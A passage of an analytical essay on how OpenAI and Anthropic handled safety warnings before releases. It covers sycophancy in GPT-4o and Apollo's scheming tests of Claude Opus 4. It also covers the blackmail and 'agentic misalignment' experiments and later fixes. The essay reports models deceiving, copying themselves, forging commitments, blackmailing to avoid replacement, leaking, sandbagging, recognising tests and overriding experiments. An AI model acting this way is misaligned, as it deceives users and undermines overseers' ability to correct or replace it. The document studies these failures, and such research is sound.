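The remark's value as a warning depends on how often testers also make it about sound models. If, for example, 50 of every 1,000 updates had a serious behavioural fault, and testers said "felt off" about 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones, they would flag 40 faulty updates and 190 sound ones. A flagged update would then have about a 17% chance of being faulty. Cancelling all 230 would be foolish, but a 17% chance of a serious fault in a product with 500 million weekly users easily justifies a few days' investigation.

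When testers give a vague warning, a developer's first job is to find out what they noticed. OpenAI could have postponed the launch while somebody wrote a test, though it described its options as launching the update or withholding it. Staff could, for example, have given the old and new versions the same 200 bad plans and counted how many each endorsed. If the old version had endorsed 10% and the new one 30%, the gap would have been about five times its standard error, far too large to be chance.

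The favourable results did not resolve the testers' doubts either. If users like flattery, a sycophantic model should do well in an A/B test, perhaps better than an honest one. The offline evaluations did not measure sycophancy, so they too could have looked good whether or not the model was sycophantic. The testers' evidence of a problem was weak, but OpenAI overruled it using results that had almost no bearing on that problem. Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

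The defence would be stronger if OpenAI's testers said nearly every model "felt off", because the remark would then not help distinguish bad models from good ones. OpenAI either has the records to check this or could start keeping them, by logging each doubt before launch and checking later whether it proved right. If the Times's sources are correct, the warning was more specific than "felt off", because the team had already identified excessive validation as the problem.

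### Before the launch

On the public evidence, OpenAI did not change the model, its safeguards, its audience or its release date in response to the testers' warning, so there is no fix whose cause or scope anyone could examine. OpenAI described no outside test of the update. It normally used external red teamers for frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle. The users in the A/B test were outsiders, but nobody had asked them to look for faults. OpenAI also had no threshold for unacceptable sycophancy.

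OpenAI did at least consider withholding the update, and it later called the launch "the wrong call", but neither fact changes the verdict.

### After the launch

OpenAI's response after release was fast and substantial, and a withdrawal is normally strong evidence that a developer took a fault seriously. This rollback is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a fault that users enjoyed or failed to notice, because by then it was responding to its users, and public ridicule had given it a commercial reason to act. A model that lied skilfully about its work might run for months before anyone complained, because such lies are harder to spot than crude flattery.

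Waiting until after release gave OpenAI much better evidence than a few testers could provide, but it exposed users to any harm the model caused in the meantime. OpenAI could restore the old model because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers, but that could not undo the effects of advice people had already followed.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. They did not attribute these cases to the few days HH was in use, and such problems had begun before then.

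OpenAI made a deeper fix in August 2025 with a new default model, GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

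The trials with real users are the better evidence. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to lower its sycophancy score, so a low score on similar messages might mean only that the model had learned a kind of flattery that the scoring missed. Real conversations are more varied, although a grader unable to recognize that kind of flattery would miss it there too. The size of the drop also suggests how much sycophancy remained after the rollback.

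In October, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Researchers at MIT also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. These tests covered more than sycophancy, but they were independent and examined GPT-5 after its release, when people were using it.

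Many users disliked the change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that some had become attached to GPT-4o and complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport, and that Altman soon brought the old model back for paying customers. OpenAI had fixed the default model but left the flattering one available to some of the people most attached to it.

### The promise to block launches

In its second post-mortem, OpenAI promised to change how it approves models:

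- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even if A/B tests looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the pre-launch review and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would check more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec.
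- It would sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI clearly adopted the new tests. Besides the work on GPT-5, it checked at least one small update for sycophancy, a change that made GPT-5 warmer soon after release. OpenAI announced the change and reported that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its user forum. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI now gives more weight to the judgment of hands-on testers.

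Evidence that a bad result could stop a launch took longer to appear. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The next month OpenAI released GPT-5.1, whose Instant version it described as more conversational. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on offline tests of mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model despite these results and promised to keep investigating.

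That decision may have been sensible. The declines were slight, the tests used deliberately difficult conversations, and Instant still did better than the August version of GPT-5. But OpenAI didn't say what score would have made it hold the model back, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

A similar conflict arose in March 2026. For the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the model in long simulated conversations that adapted to its answers, a clear improvement on tests with a fixed script. OpenAI reported that the share of responses in these simulations that complied with its policy on emotional reliance rose from 95.2% for GPT-5.2 to 99.2% for the new model. But the new model did worse than GPT-5.2 on self-harm in both the standard and the simulated tests. OpenAI released it after seeing no increase in undesirable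 responses on self-harm in trials with real users, and promised to investigate the disparity after launch.

As in April 2025, OpenAI let good results from user trials outweigh a warning sign from another source. This time the trials at least measured the fault, rather than whether people liked the model. They may still have been too small to be conclusive, since OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 addendum that A/B tests give imprecise estimates of such rare responses. Much clearer evidence that bad behaviour could block a launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns from internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

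## Claude Opus 4: retraining after an outside tester advised against deployment

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic received a much more explicit warning than OpenAI's testers had given about GPT-4o. It had hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, its next flagship model, for sabotage and deception. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that snapshot, even inside the company. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version on May 22 without first asking Apollo to repeat its tests.

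### What Apollo tested

Apollo used tests it had first published in December 2024. In most of them, the model acts as an agent that uses software tools to carry out a task for a fictional company. During the task, it learns something that puts its goal in conflict with what the people in charge want, such as a plan to replace it with another model. Apollo records whether the model then schemes, for example by copying itself to another server or lying about what it has done.

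Apollo's tests vary in how strongly they push the model toward a goal. In the "strong goal nudge", the instructions give the model a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and tell it that nothing else matters. The weaker form only states the goal. One test gives the model no goal and checks whether it deliberately does badly (sandbagging) to avoid having its abilities removed. Scheming in that test is the clearest sign of a tendency the model acquired in training, because the instructions gave it no goal.

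Anthropic printed Apollo's summary in the system card. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived strategically more than any other frontier model it had studied, was more proactive than earlier models in undermining its operators, and sometimes kept up a lie when questioned. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* includes the most extreme transcript. Working for a fictional farming company, the model forged a "legally binding" animal welfare commitment with fake signatures and $5 billion in penalties. It also hid several backup copies of itself and wrote scripts to restore its preferred settings after it was replaced. The plan would probably have failed even in the toy setting, because the model had misconfigured one of the scheduled jobs.

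Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe this way, and found it weaker than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems. Apollo advised against deployment because of how often the snapshot schemed when deception was useful. It also worried that the model schemed at least occasionally on almost all the tests without a nudge.

### Anthropic's diagnosis and repair

Anthropic did not dispute the findings. Its own staff had seen much the same behaviour in that snapshot, and they attributed most of it to the model obeying harmful system prompts far too readily. Anthropic pointed out that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", that none used an ordinary assistant's instructions, and that details like a company named "SocialMedia Co." made the real level of risk hard to judge. But it called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier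 model, "highly concerning".

Given a system prompt to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. In another set of tests, early snapshots were given system prompts to run an app that deceived its users, for instance by selling them fake medical products, and they complied almost every time.

While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only finetuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. (Finetuning is the later training that shapes how a model behaves.) In a thread on X on launch day, Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that a colleague had noticed the omission and mentioned it on Slack. The cause was at least partly a typo in a configuration file. Anthropic restored the data but did not think the omission explained everything, and made several other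 changes to its alignment training. In the tests with deceptive apps, the final model's compliance rate fell back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models.

Anthropic found a specific error, corrected it, and then tested the behaviour the error should have affected, which is a better response than retraining until a test passes. It had not yet shown that the correction would stop the scheming Apollo had reported.

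### The evidence for the released model

Most of Anthropic's evidence on that point came from an automated auditor, an AI model that plays a user and tries to provoke bad behaviour. The auditor can write the system prompt, invent the results of the tested model's actions, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. Researchers gave it 207 starting instructions, some similar in spirit to Apollo's tests, and it held 414 conversations with the final snapshot. Another Claude model then scored each conversation. Partly because of these audits, Anthropic wrote that it believed the model's behaviour in scenarios like Apollo's was now "roughly in line with other deployed models". It also said it had no results for the final model on Apollo's own tests.

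Anthropic had used some of the auditor's prompts in training, which could have spoiled the audit. Its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) put the number at a few dozen and reported no appreciable change in behaviour, even in the narrow areas those prompts addressed. Otherwise, the results of its alignment tests had mostly influenced broad decisions, such as how much harmlessness training to use, and the researchers kept adding new scenarios. Contamination therefore looks like a minor problem. A larger one is that Anthropic chose the scenarios and ran the audit itself while preparing for a launch.

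Anthropic disclosed problems it had not fixed. If the final model believed it had already started to escape from the company's servers, it would generally continue, because Anthropic had added training against this only very late. The company relied on its security to prevent a real escape, and on its finding that models rarely start such attempts. The final model also still resorted to blackmail in one contrived scenario. In 58 of the 414 audit conversations, it took drastic steps that nobody had directly asked for, compared with 45 for Sonnet 3.7. The difference could be due to chance, but Opus 4's actions were often more extreme, such as emailing regulators about a fraud.

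Bowman wrote that none of the worrying behaviours was "totally gone", but that they were delicate and hard to provoke. Jan Leike, who headed Anthropic's safety work, was more upbeat at the launch, saying, "I think we ended up in a really good spot," according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025).

### The missing retest

Critics quickly noticed that Apollo had tested a different version of the model from the one released. The Center for AI Safety (2025), an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that Apollo did not appear to have re-evaluated the released version. A reader commenting on Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* praised the system card overall but found it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, was told "don't deploy", and then did not hire it again for the final tests.

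They were right about the period before launch, but a retest followed. On June 19, four weeks after the release, Apollo Research published a comparison of the two versions, with Anthropic's permission. Without a nudge, the released model schemed about half as often as the early snapshot, a statistically significant drop. It improved on five tests and got worse on one. With the strong nudge, it improved on four and got worse on three, and the overall rate did not change significantly.

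The retest was close to a held-out test. Anthropic could read Apollo's published paper, but Apollo had not shared the full details of its evaluations. Anthropic could therefore hardly have trained the model to pass those exact scenarios, and the halving is good evidence that the retraining changed more than the behaviour Anthropic had been measuring. The halving also occurred in the milder setting, which is closer to ordinary use.

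The results fit Anthropic's diagnosis less well. If the snapshot schemed mainly because it obeyed system prompts too readily, fixing that should have reduced scheming most under the strongest prompts, but Apollo found the opposite. One possible explanation is that Apollo's strong prompts are insistent without being obviously harmful. A model that has learned to refuse a drug dealer's orders may still go too far when told that renewable energy is all that matters. Apollo had also designed the strong nudge to override a model's inclinations and test whether it *could* scheme, and it now thinks the scores mix ability with inclination in a way that is hard to separate. If so, the unchanged rate may partly reflect the model's unchanged ability to scheme.

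Anthropic's prediction that the final model would be roughly in line with others was also too optimistic, at least compared with Anthropic's other models. Even after the drop, Opus 4 schemed more without a nudge than any Claude Sonnet model Apollo tested. It may have compared better with rivals' models. Apollo had not yet tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when it described the early snapshot as the worst it had seen.

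A retest before launch looks feasible, though time would have been short. Apollo gives its scenarios believable dates, which suggest when it ran them. A transcript from the early snapshot contains the date April 29, and one from the released model contains May 28. If the dates are roughly right, Anthropic had about three weeks between Apollo's first test and the launch, and Apollo was testing the released model within a week of the launch. However, Anthropic was still changing the model late in training, so the final version may have existed for only a few days before launch.

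Other releases suggest that a developer can have an outside tester assess a near-final model if it wants to. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists Apollo's tests of near-final versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 for their 2026 system cards. In September 2025, Apollo again assessed a snapshot of an Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found both sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

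Outsiders also tested the released Opus 4. OpenAI ran 13 agent scenarios created by Apollo as part of a joint exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Reasoning models showed both the highest and the lowest rates of scheming, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. A later study by OpenAI and Apollo found covert misbehaviour in Opus 4 and several competing models. Neither study compared the released model with the early snapshot, so Apollo's June post remains the best evidence of what the retraining achieved.

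### Whether one obvious fault hid others

The objection that auditors busy with easy faults may miss the hard ones has some merit here. The snapshot's excessive obedience was so obvious that auditors could easily have mistaken any scheming with a different cause for another example of it.

Suppose that excessive obedience makes a model scheme in 40% of runs, and that an unrelated fault makes it scheme in 4%. Testers would see scheming in about 42 of 100 runs, and would reasonably blame obedience for all of it, because only two or three of those runs would be due to the second fault alone. After the developer fixes the excessive obedience, the model would still scheme in 4% of runs. The developer could not discover the second fault by reasoning about the first, however good its diagnosis, but a new set of 100 runs would have about a 98% chance of exposing it.

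The blogger nostalgebraist took the worry further and asked whether the system card of a deceptive, misaligned model, released by a company that wrongly believed it had checked enough, would have looked much the same. (nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Opus 4 was really so dangerous, but thought that very little of the reason for doubt came from the card.)

Claude Opus 4 is unlikely to have concealed a fault through hundreds of audits, because it was bad at hiding things even when told to. When Anthropic instructed it to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning, it never succeeded, whereas Sonnet 3.7 had succeeded 12% of the time. Anthropic had also tried its auditing methods on two models that researchers had deliberately trained to have hidden faults, and the methods caught both. This argument will weaken as models get better at concealment,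 and it applies only to deliberate deception. A fault can also go unnoticed because nobody thinks to test for it. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the risk report that November, Bowman (2025) said he was fairly convinced that current models had no latent malign intentions, but that nobody could rule out rare failures in which something in the context makes a model act out of character.

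The case for Anthropic's approach is that developers test early snapshots to find faults. Bowman had described the method in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*. Developers audit a model several times during training, and when they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, go back as far as necessary, and train again. On this view, a terrible early result is no more scandalous than a bug in unfinished software. Early snapshots are also erratic, and Bowman wrote that anyone looking for bad behaviour in one will find "everything and nothing".

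This is a good reason to test early, and Anthropic would have been worse off had it waited. The developer still needs to test again, because the method requires repeating the audits after retraining. Bowman's essay also warns about repeating them with the same few tests. Each round of fixing what the tests catch favours models that happen to pass them, so a developer with only two or three kinds of test could end up with a model that evades them all after a handful of rounds. A second opinion from Apollo would have been valuable partly because Anthropic knew less about how to pass Apollo's tests.

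The evidence about Opus 4's other faults gives some support to both sides. Despite the model's excessive obedience, Anthropic's auditors noticed that an early version sometimes behaved like the deceptive AI in one of the company's own experiments, and they traced this to some 150,000 published transcripts that had ended up in the training data. But the audits missed another fault. Anthropic's early tests of how Opus 4 treated deluded users had been largely encouraging. After the release, a larger study of longer conversations found that the model often came to affirm an obvious delusion when a simulated user kept insisting on it. Anthropic called this its most concerning new finding since the system card. Nothing suggests that excessive obedience had hidden this fault, and Apollo's tests would probably not have caught it either, but it shows that a model can still have serious undiscovered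 faults after its developer has fixed the known ones.

### How far Anthropic heeded the warning

Anthropic heeded the warning in that it changed the model in ways relevant to the problem. It is harder to say how much credit Apollo deserves. Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour, and according to Bowman, a staff member spotted the missing data. The company would very likely have retrained the model without Apollo's report. Withholding the early snapshot is also weak evidence that the warning made a difference, because customers would probably never have received that snapshot anyway.

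Apollo's advice also covered internal use, but there is less evidence on that part. Staff piloted the model before launch, and in an organised exercise they each spent at least an hour with near-final versions. They filed more than 100 formal reports on Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4, none of which raised a major new alignment concern.

Apollo later doubted whether its advice had been right. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards the company planned, and it found it hard to generalise from toy scenarios to real use. In June it called its advice a "soft recommendation" and said it thought more accurate advice would have been for Anthropic to investigate where the scheming came from, especially when it occurred without a nudge, and do more safety training before deploying the model. Anthropic did the extra training and at least part of the investigation. But Apollo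 wrote this version with hindsight, and its original advice to Anthropic was blunter.

No rule made the release depend on the outcome. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required tests for help with weapons, hacking and autonomous capabilities, but set no limit on how often a model could deceive. The company released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude 4 You*, cited them as a sign that Anthropic reacts reasonably to what it finds. But Anthropic added those safeguards because the model might help someone build a biological weapon, not because of its scheming.

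In April, soon after Apollo's results, Anthropic could have set a limit on how often the final model schemed in Apollo's tests without a nudge. Opus 4 would have failed if the limit had been Sonnet 3.7's rate, but would have roughly passed if the rate had only needed to fall by half. Either rule would have required Anthropic to learn before the launch what Apollo reported four weeks after it.

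## The blackmail test: a general fix or a patch for one scenario

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with another fault that it had measured and published but not repaired. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Its system prompt told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. Anthropic reported that the model did this in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

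Earlier Claude models had also blackmailed the engineer, but less often. Anthropic also said that Opus 4 strongly preferred honest methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, and that the testers had deliberately left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reported these caveats along with the blackmail. Anthropic published the result on launch day and judged that the concerns it had found in Opus 4 were not a "major new risk".

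### The larger study

In June 2025 Anthropic published a fuller study, *Agentic Misalignment*, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. The title is their term for a model choosing a harmful action that no one asked for, to reach a goal or avoid being replaced.

The researchers gave 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers the role of Alex, an AI that oversees a fictional company's email and can send messages without human approval. In the main version, the system prompt gives Alex the goal of serving American interests. Alex then learns that the company is adopting a more global outlook and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and install a system that shares the new outlook. Alex also learns that Kyle is having an affair. In a second scenario, Alex works for a military contractor and can leak confidential blueprints to a rival company.

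The researchers varied the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately, and ran each version 100 times per model. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
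| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked documents, in a single run. So the models were responding to the pressure, not just exploiting any secret they came across. Instructions forbidding the use of personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

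The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, misbehave, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary use. The table is also a poor ranking of companies, because nobody searched as hard for scenarios that would make the other models misbehave.

### What is right in the charge that the test was contrived

Fortune (2025) called the scenario contrived in its report on the release, but thought it showed that the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning. The forum commenter's objection to the single value-laden goal was more specific. Anthropic itself listed several artificial features of the test. These objections concern different features, and the evidence is better on some than on others.

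The complaint about the goal holds for some models but not for Opus 4. Without the goal, GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing altogether and Sonnet 3.7 almost did, so the goal caused most of the blackmail in those two models. Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs, even though the emails now described a replacement with the same priorities.

The complaint about the missing alternatives is correct. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was unreachable, and that anyone who took over from Kyle would agree with him. Real employees and software agents can usually ask somebody. The natural follow-up is to restore these options one at a time. If the blackmail rate drops to almost nothing once the chief executive can answer an email, the danger is confined to agents with no honest alternative, but the objection fails if the rate stays at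 20%. Anthropic said Opus 4 preferred to send pleas, which suggests a large drop, but the company gave no rate.

Anthropic also conceded that the prompts put the important facts next to each other. It compared this to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown on stage must eventually go off. A model that reads about an affair and a shutdown in quick succession may infer that it is meant to use the affair to prevent the shutdown. To test this, researchers could bury the affair among thousands of dull emails, along with other secrets that are no use to the model.

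The model may also have recognised the scenario as fiction and played along. To test this, the researchers told Opus 4 to work out first whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Across 500 runs, it wrote that it was being evaluated in 64.8% and that the situation was real in 21.4%, and took no position in the rest. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called an evaluation. A model that was playing along should have used blackmail more often in the runs it called an evaluation.

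That comparison is weaker than a proper experiment because the researchers did not control what the model believed. A run already heading towards blackmail might describe the situation as real, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour. The notice also removed most of the blackmail just by raising the possibility of a test. Opus 4 blackmailed in between 16% and 30% of the 500 runs, depending on what happened in the undecided ones, which is far below its usual rate. This effect matters a great deal for interpreting later models' scores.

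Something similar has since happened outside a designed test, when an AI agent tried to coerce a person who stood in its way. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent's owner may have influenced its behaviour, and we can't tell from one incident how common such behaviour is.

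### Caveat or dismissal

A developer should acknowledge the caveats to its own finding without dismissing the finding, as Anthropic did in the June study. Alongside the caveats, it published control conditions, results for rivals' models and code that anyone could rerun. It also noted that more realistic scenarios might produce more blackmail.

In the May system card, Anthropic came closer to dismissing the warning. It wrote that such extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit, and it released the model with the behaviour intact. It had other reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, including the model's general preference for safe behaviour and its inability to act subtly. An 84% rate in a situation that almost never arises may also produce very few real cases. But Anthropic had not yet published any test of whether the scenario's artificial features explained the result.

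### Opus 4 under the five questions

No public evidence shows that this warning changed Opus 4, its release date or who could use it. Anthropic's retraining and stricter safeguards addressed other problems, and the released version still blackmailed the engineer. There is therefore no fix to check on held-out tests.

Apollo had seen only an early snapshot of Opus 4. Anthropic's safety framework set no limit on behaviour such as blackmail, so even a rate of 100%, rather than 84%, could not have stopped the release. Anthropic released the model despite the warning but disclosed it openly. This helped because other developers could run the test on their own models, and Anthropic's staff had a public failure to fix.

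### Why the model blackmailed

A year later, Anthropic explained its fix in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have carried over from training in other skills, or the safety training might have left a gap.

They concluded that the blackmail was largely due to a gap in safety training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its safety examples were conversations in which the model had no tools. That had worked for chatbots, but it taught the model little about how to behave as an agent that can send emails and change files. The researchers think that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model relied on what it had absorbed from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines, and treated the prompt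 as the opening of a dramatic story to continue.

A related test, in which a model can sabotage cancer research, provided some support for this. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was still quite high with the name Claude. Reinforcement learning on safety tasks also improved behaviour, which would be odd if faulty rewards had caused the problem.

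If this account is right, people who said the model was only playing an evil AI were partly right about the cause, but that is not much of a defence. As The Next Web (2026) argued, the harm is the same if a model is playing a role, and a real executive would be no better off if the model blackmailing him had learned the behaviour from novels.

### Training close to the test, and far from it

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on scenarios like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation. Training Sonnet 4 on these responses helped surprisingly little.

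The results improved when the examples included reasons. The researchers temporarily added instructions that made the model reason about its values, then removed the instructions and trained on the answers. They also tried a quite different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model is under no threat in these conversations and has no action to take. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour over three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word.)

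| Extra training given to Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios; the model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios; the model resists and reasons about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The two methods look equally good in the bottom two rows, apart from the cost. But the researchers also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios produced no improvement there, while the model trained on advice did best of all. The developer's own experiment therefore shows that test-like training is a patch for one scenario. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much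 overall.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last stage of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without that stage, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate in one set of experiments fell from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues write that the stories were not specifically about blackmail or situations like those in the tests, contrary to The Next Web's description of AI characters cornered in the same way as the tested model. The difference between the stories and the tests makes the result better evidence of a general fix. The benefit also survived later reinforcement learning, at least in a small model.

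These results call for some caution because Anthropic ran the experiments itself, mostly on small and medium-sized models. The researchers also tried many versions of their training data and checked how each affected scores on the blackmail test. This risks the problem Bowman had warned about with repeated audits, even if no training example resembles the test. The wider audit is a useful check on this, although Anthropic designed it too.

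### How later models reached zero

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, was the first model to score near zero. It took deceptive actions in its own interest twice in about 52,000 prompts from an expanded set of tests. Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained narrowly on scenarios like those in the tests.

Sonnet 4.5's low score therefore came partly from practice. The model also improved more broadly, with a score for misaligned behaviour less than half that of Sonnet 4 in the automated audit. Given the later experiments, that gain probably came from other changes to its training. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

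Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was the first model to receive the broader training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for general readers, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation.

Including Haiku 4.5 in that list is awkward. When Anthropic released the model in October 2025, it declined to publish full results for these tests. The model's output had often included remarks that it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency. That decision was sensible, and a perfect score seven months later did not make the results more trustworthy. The longer account is more careful, describing the 0% for Opus 4.5 as performance on the current tests and not a guarantee.

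### A changed disposition or a recognised test

By late 2025 the blackmail scenario was one of the best-known AI tests. A new model could have been trained on descriptions of it and learned which answer its developer wanted. Even without that training, a model could recognise the scenario as a test, because few real inboxes contain an affair, a shutdown and a deadline all at once.

The blackmail test's fame cannot explain the experimental results, because Kutasov and colleagues saw improvement even in models whose initial training on general text had ended before Anthropic published the study. It is harder to rule out that the models became more suspicious in general. Training on thousands of artificial traps could easily teach a model to spot traps, although conversations about other people's dilemmas seem unlikely to.

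There is good evidence that something like this happened to Sonnet 4.5. When AISI tested a snapshot in situations where the model learned of its replacement, the model mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo saw unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1, and could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's honesty. Anthropic's researchers found that activity patterns inside the model associated with fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* concluded that the model appeared to have learned to recognise when it was being set up.

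Anthropic then suppressed those patterns and others like them. In some tests the model misbehaved more, though never more than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, and usually less. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained some but not all of the improvement. That seems fair for most of the settings it tried, but in the worst of them much of the improvement could have disappeared even though the model was no worse than the older ones. The most common failure was going along with harmful requests, rather than scheming for the model's own ends.

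The figures for Opus 4 give a rough idea of how much recognition alone could achieve. If Sonnet 4.5 had kept Opus 4's dispositions but recognised every test, it would have misbehaved in about 6.5% of runs, or some 3,400 times in 52,000, but it misbehaved only twice. The comparison is loose, because the 6.5% comes from one scenario and the 52,000 prompts covered several. Still, the gap is too large for better recognition to be the only change. The model must also have learned to behave differently, either when it suspected a test or in general, and the score does not show which.

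Newer models raise the same doubt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into text. When Claude passed blackmail tests without writing anything about being tested, the translations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The translations can be wrong, and sometimes include details that are not in the original text. However, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that the method detected less suspicion when they made prompts more realistic, as it should if it measures something real. Claude Opus 4.6 openly voiced suspicion more than 5% of the time in only one of 16 evaluations they gave it, the blackmail test.

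A score of zero on this test is therefore weak evidence about whether a recent Claude model would blackmail a real executive. New scenarios are more informative. In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues put newer models into simulated jobs, including one at an AI laboratory where the model has objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Several Claude models often blocked or altered the experiment without permission, but they told the team what they had done. None of them sabotaged it in secret, which a Gemini model frequently did.

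The researchers were looking for failures, so these results cannot show how common such behaviour is. They do suggest that Claude's improvement extends beyond blackmail, at least to secrecy. A model that overrules its employer openly is easier to correct than one that does so covertly, but it still exceeds its authority.

### The later models under the five questions

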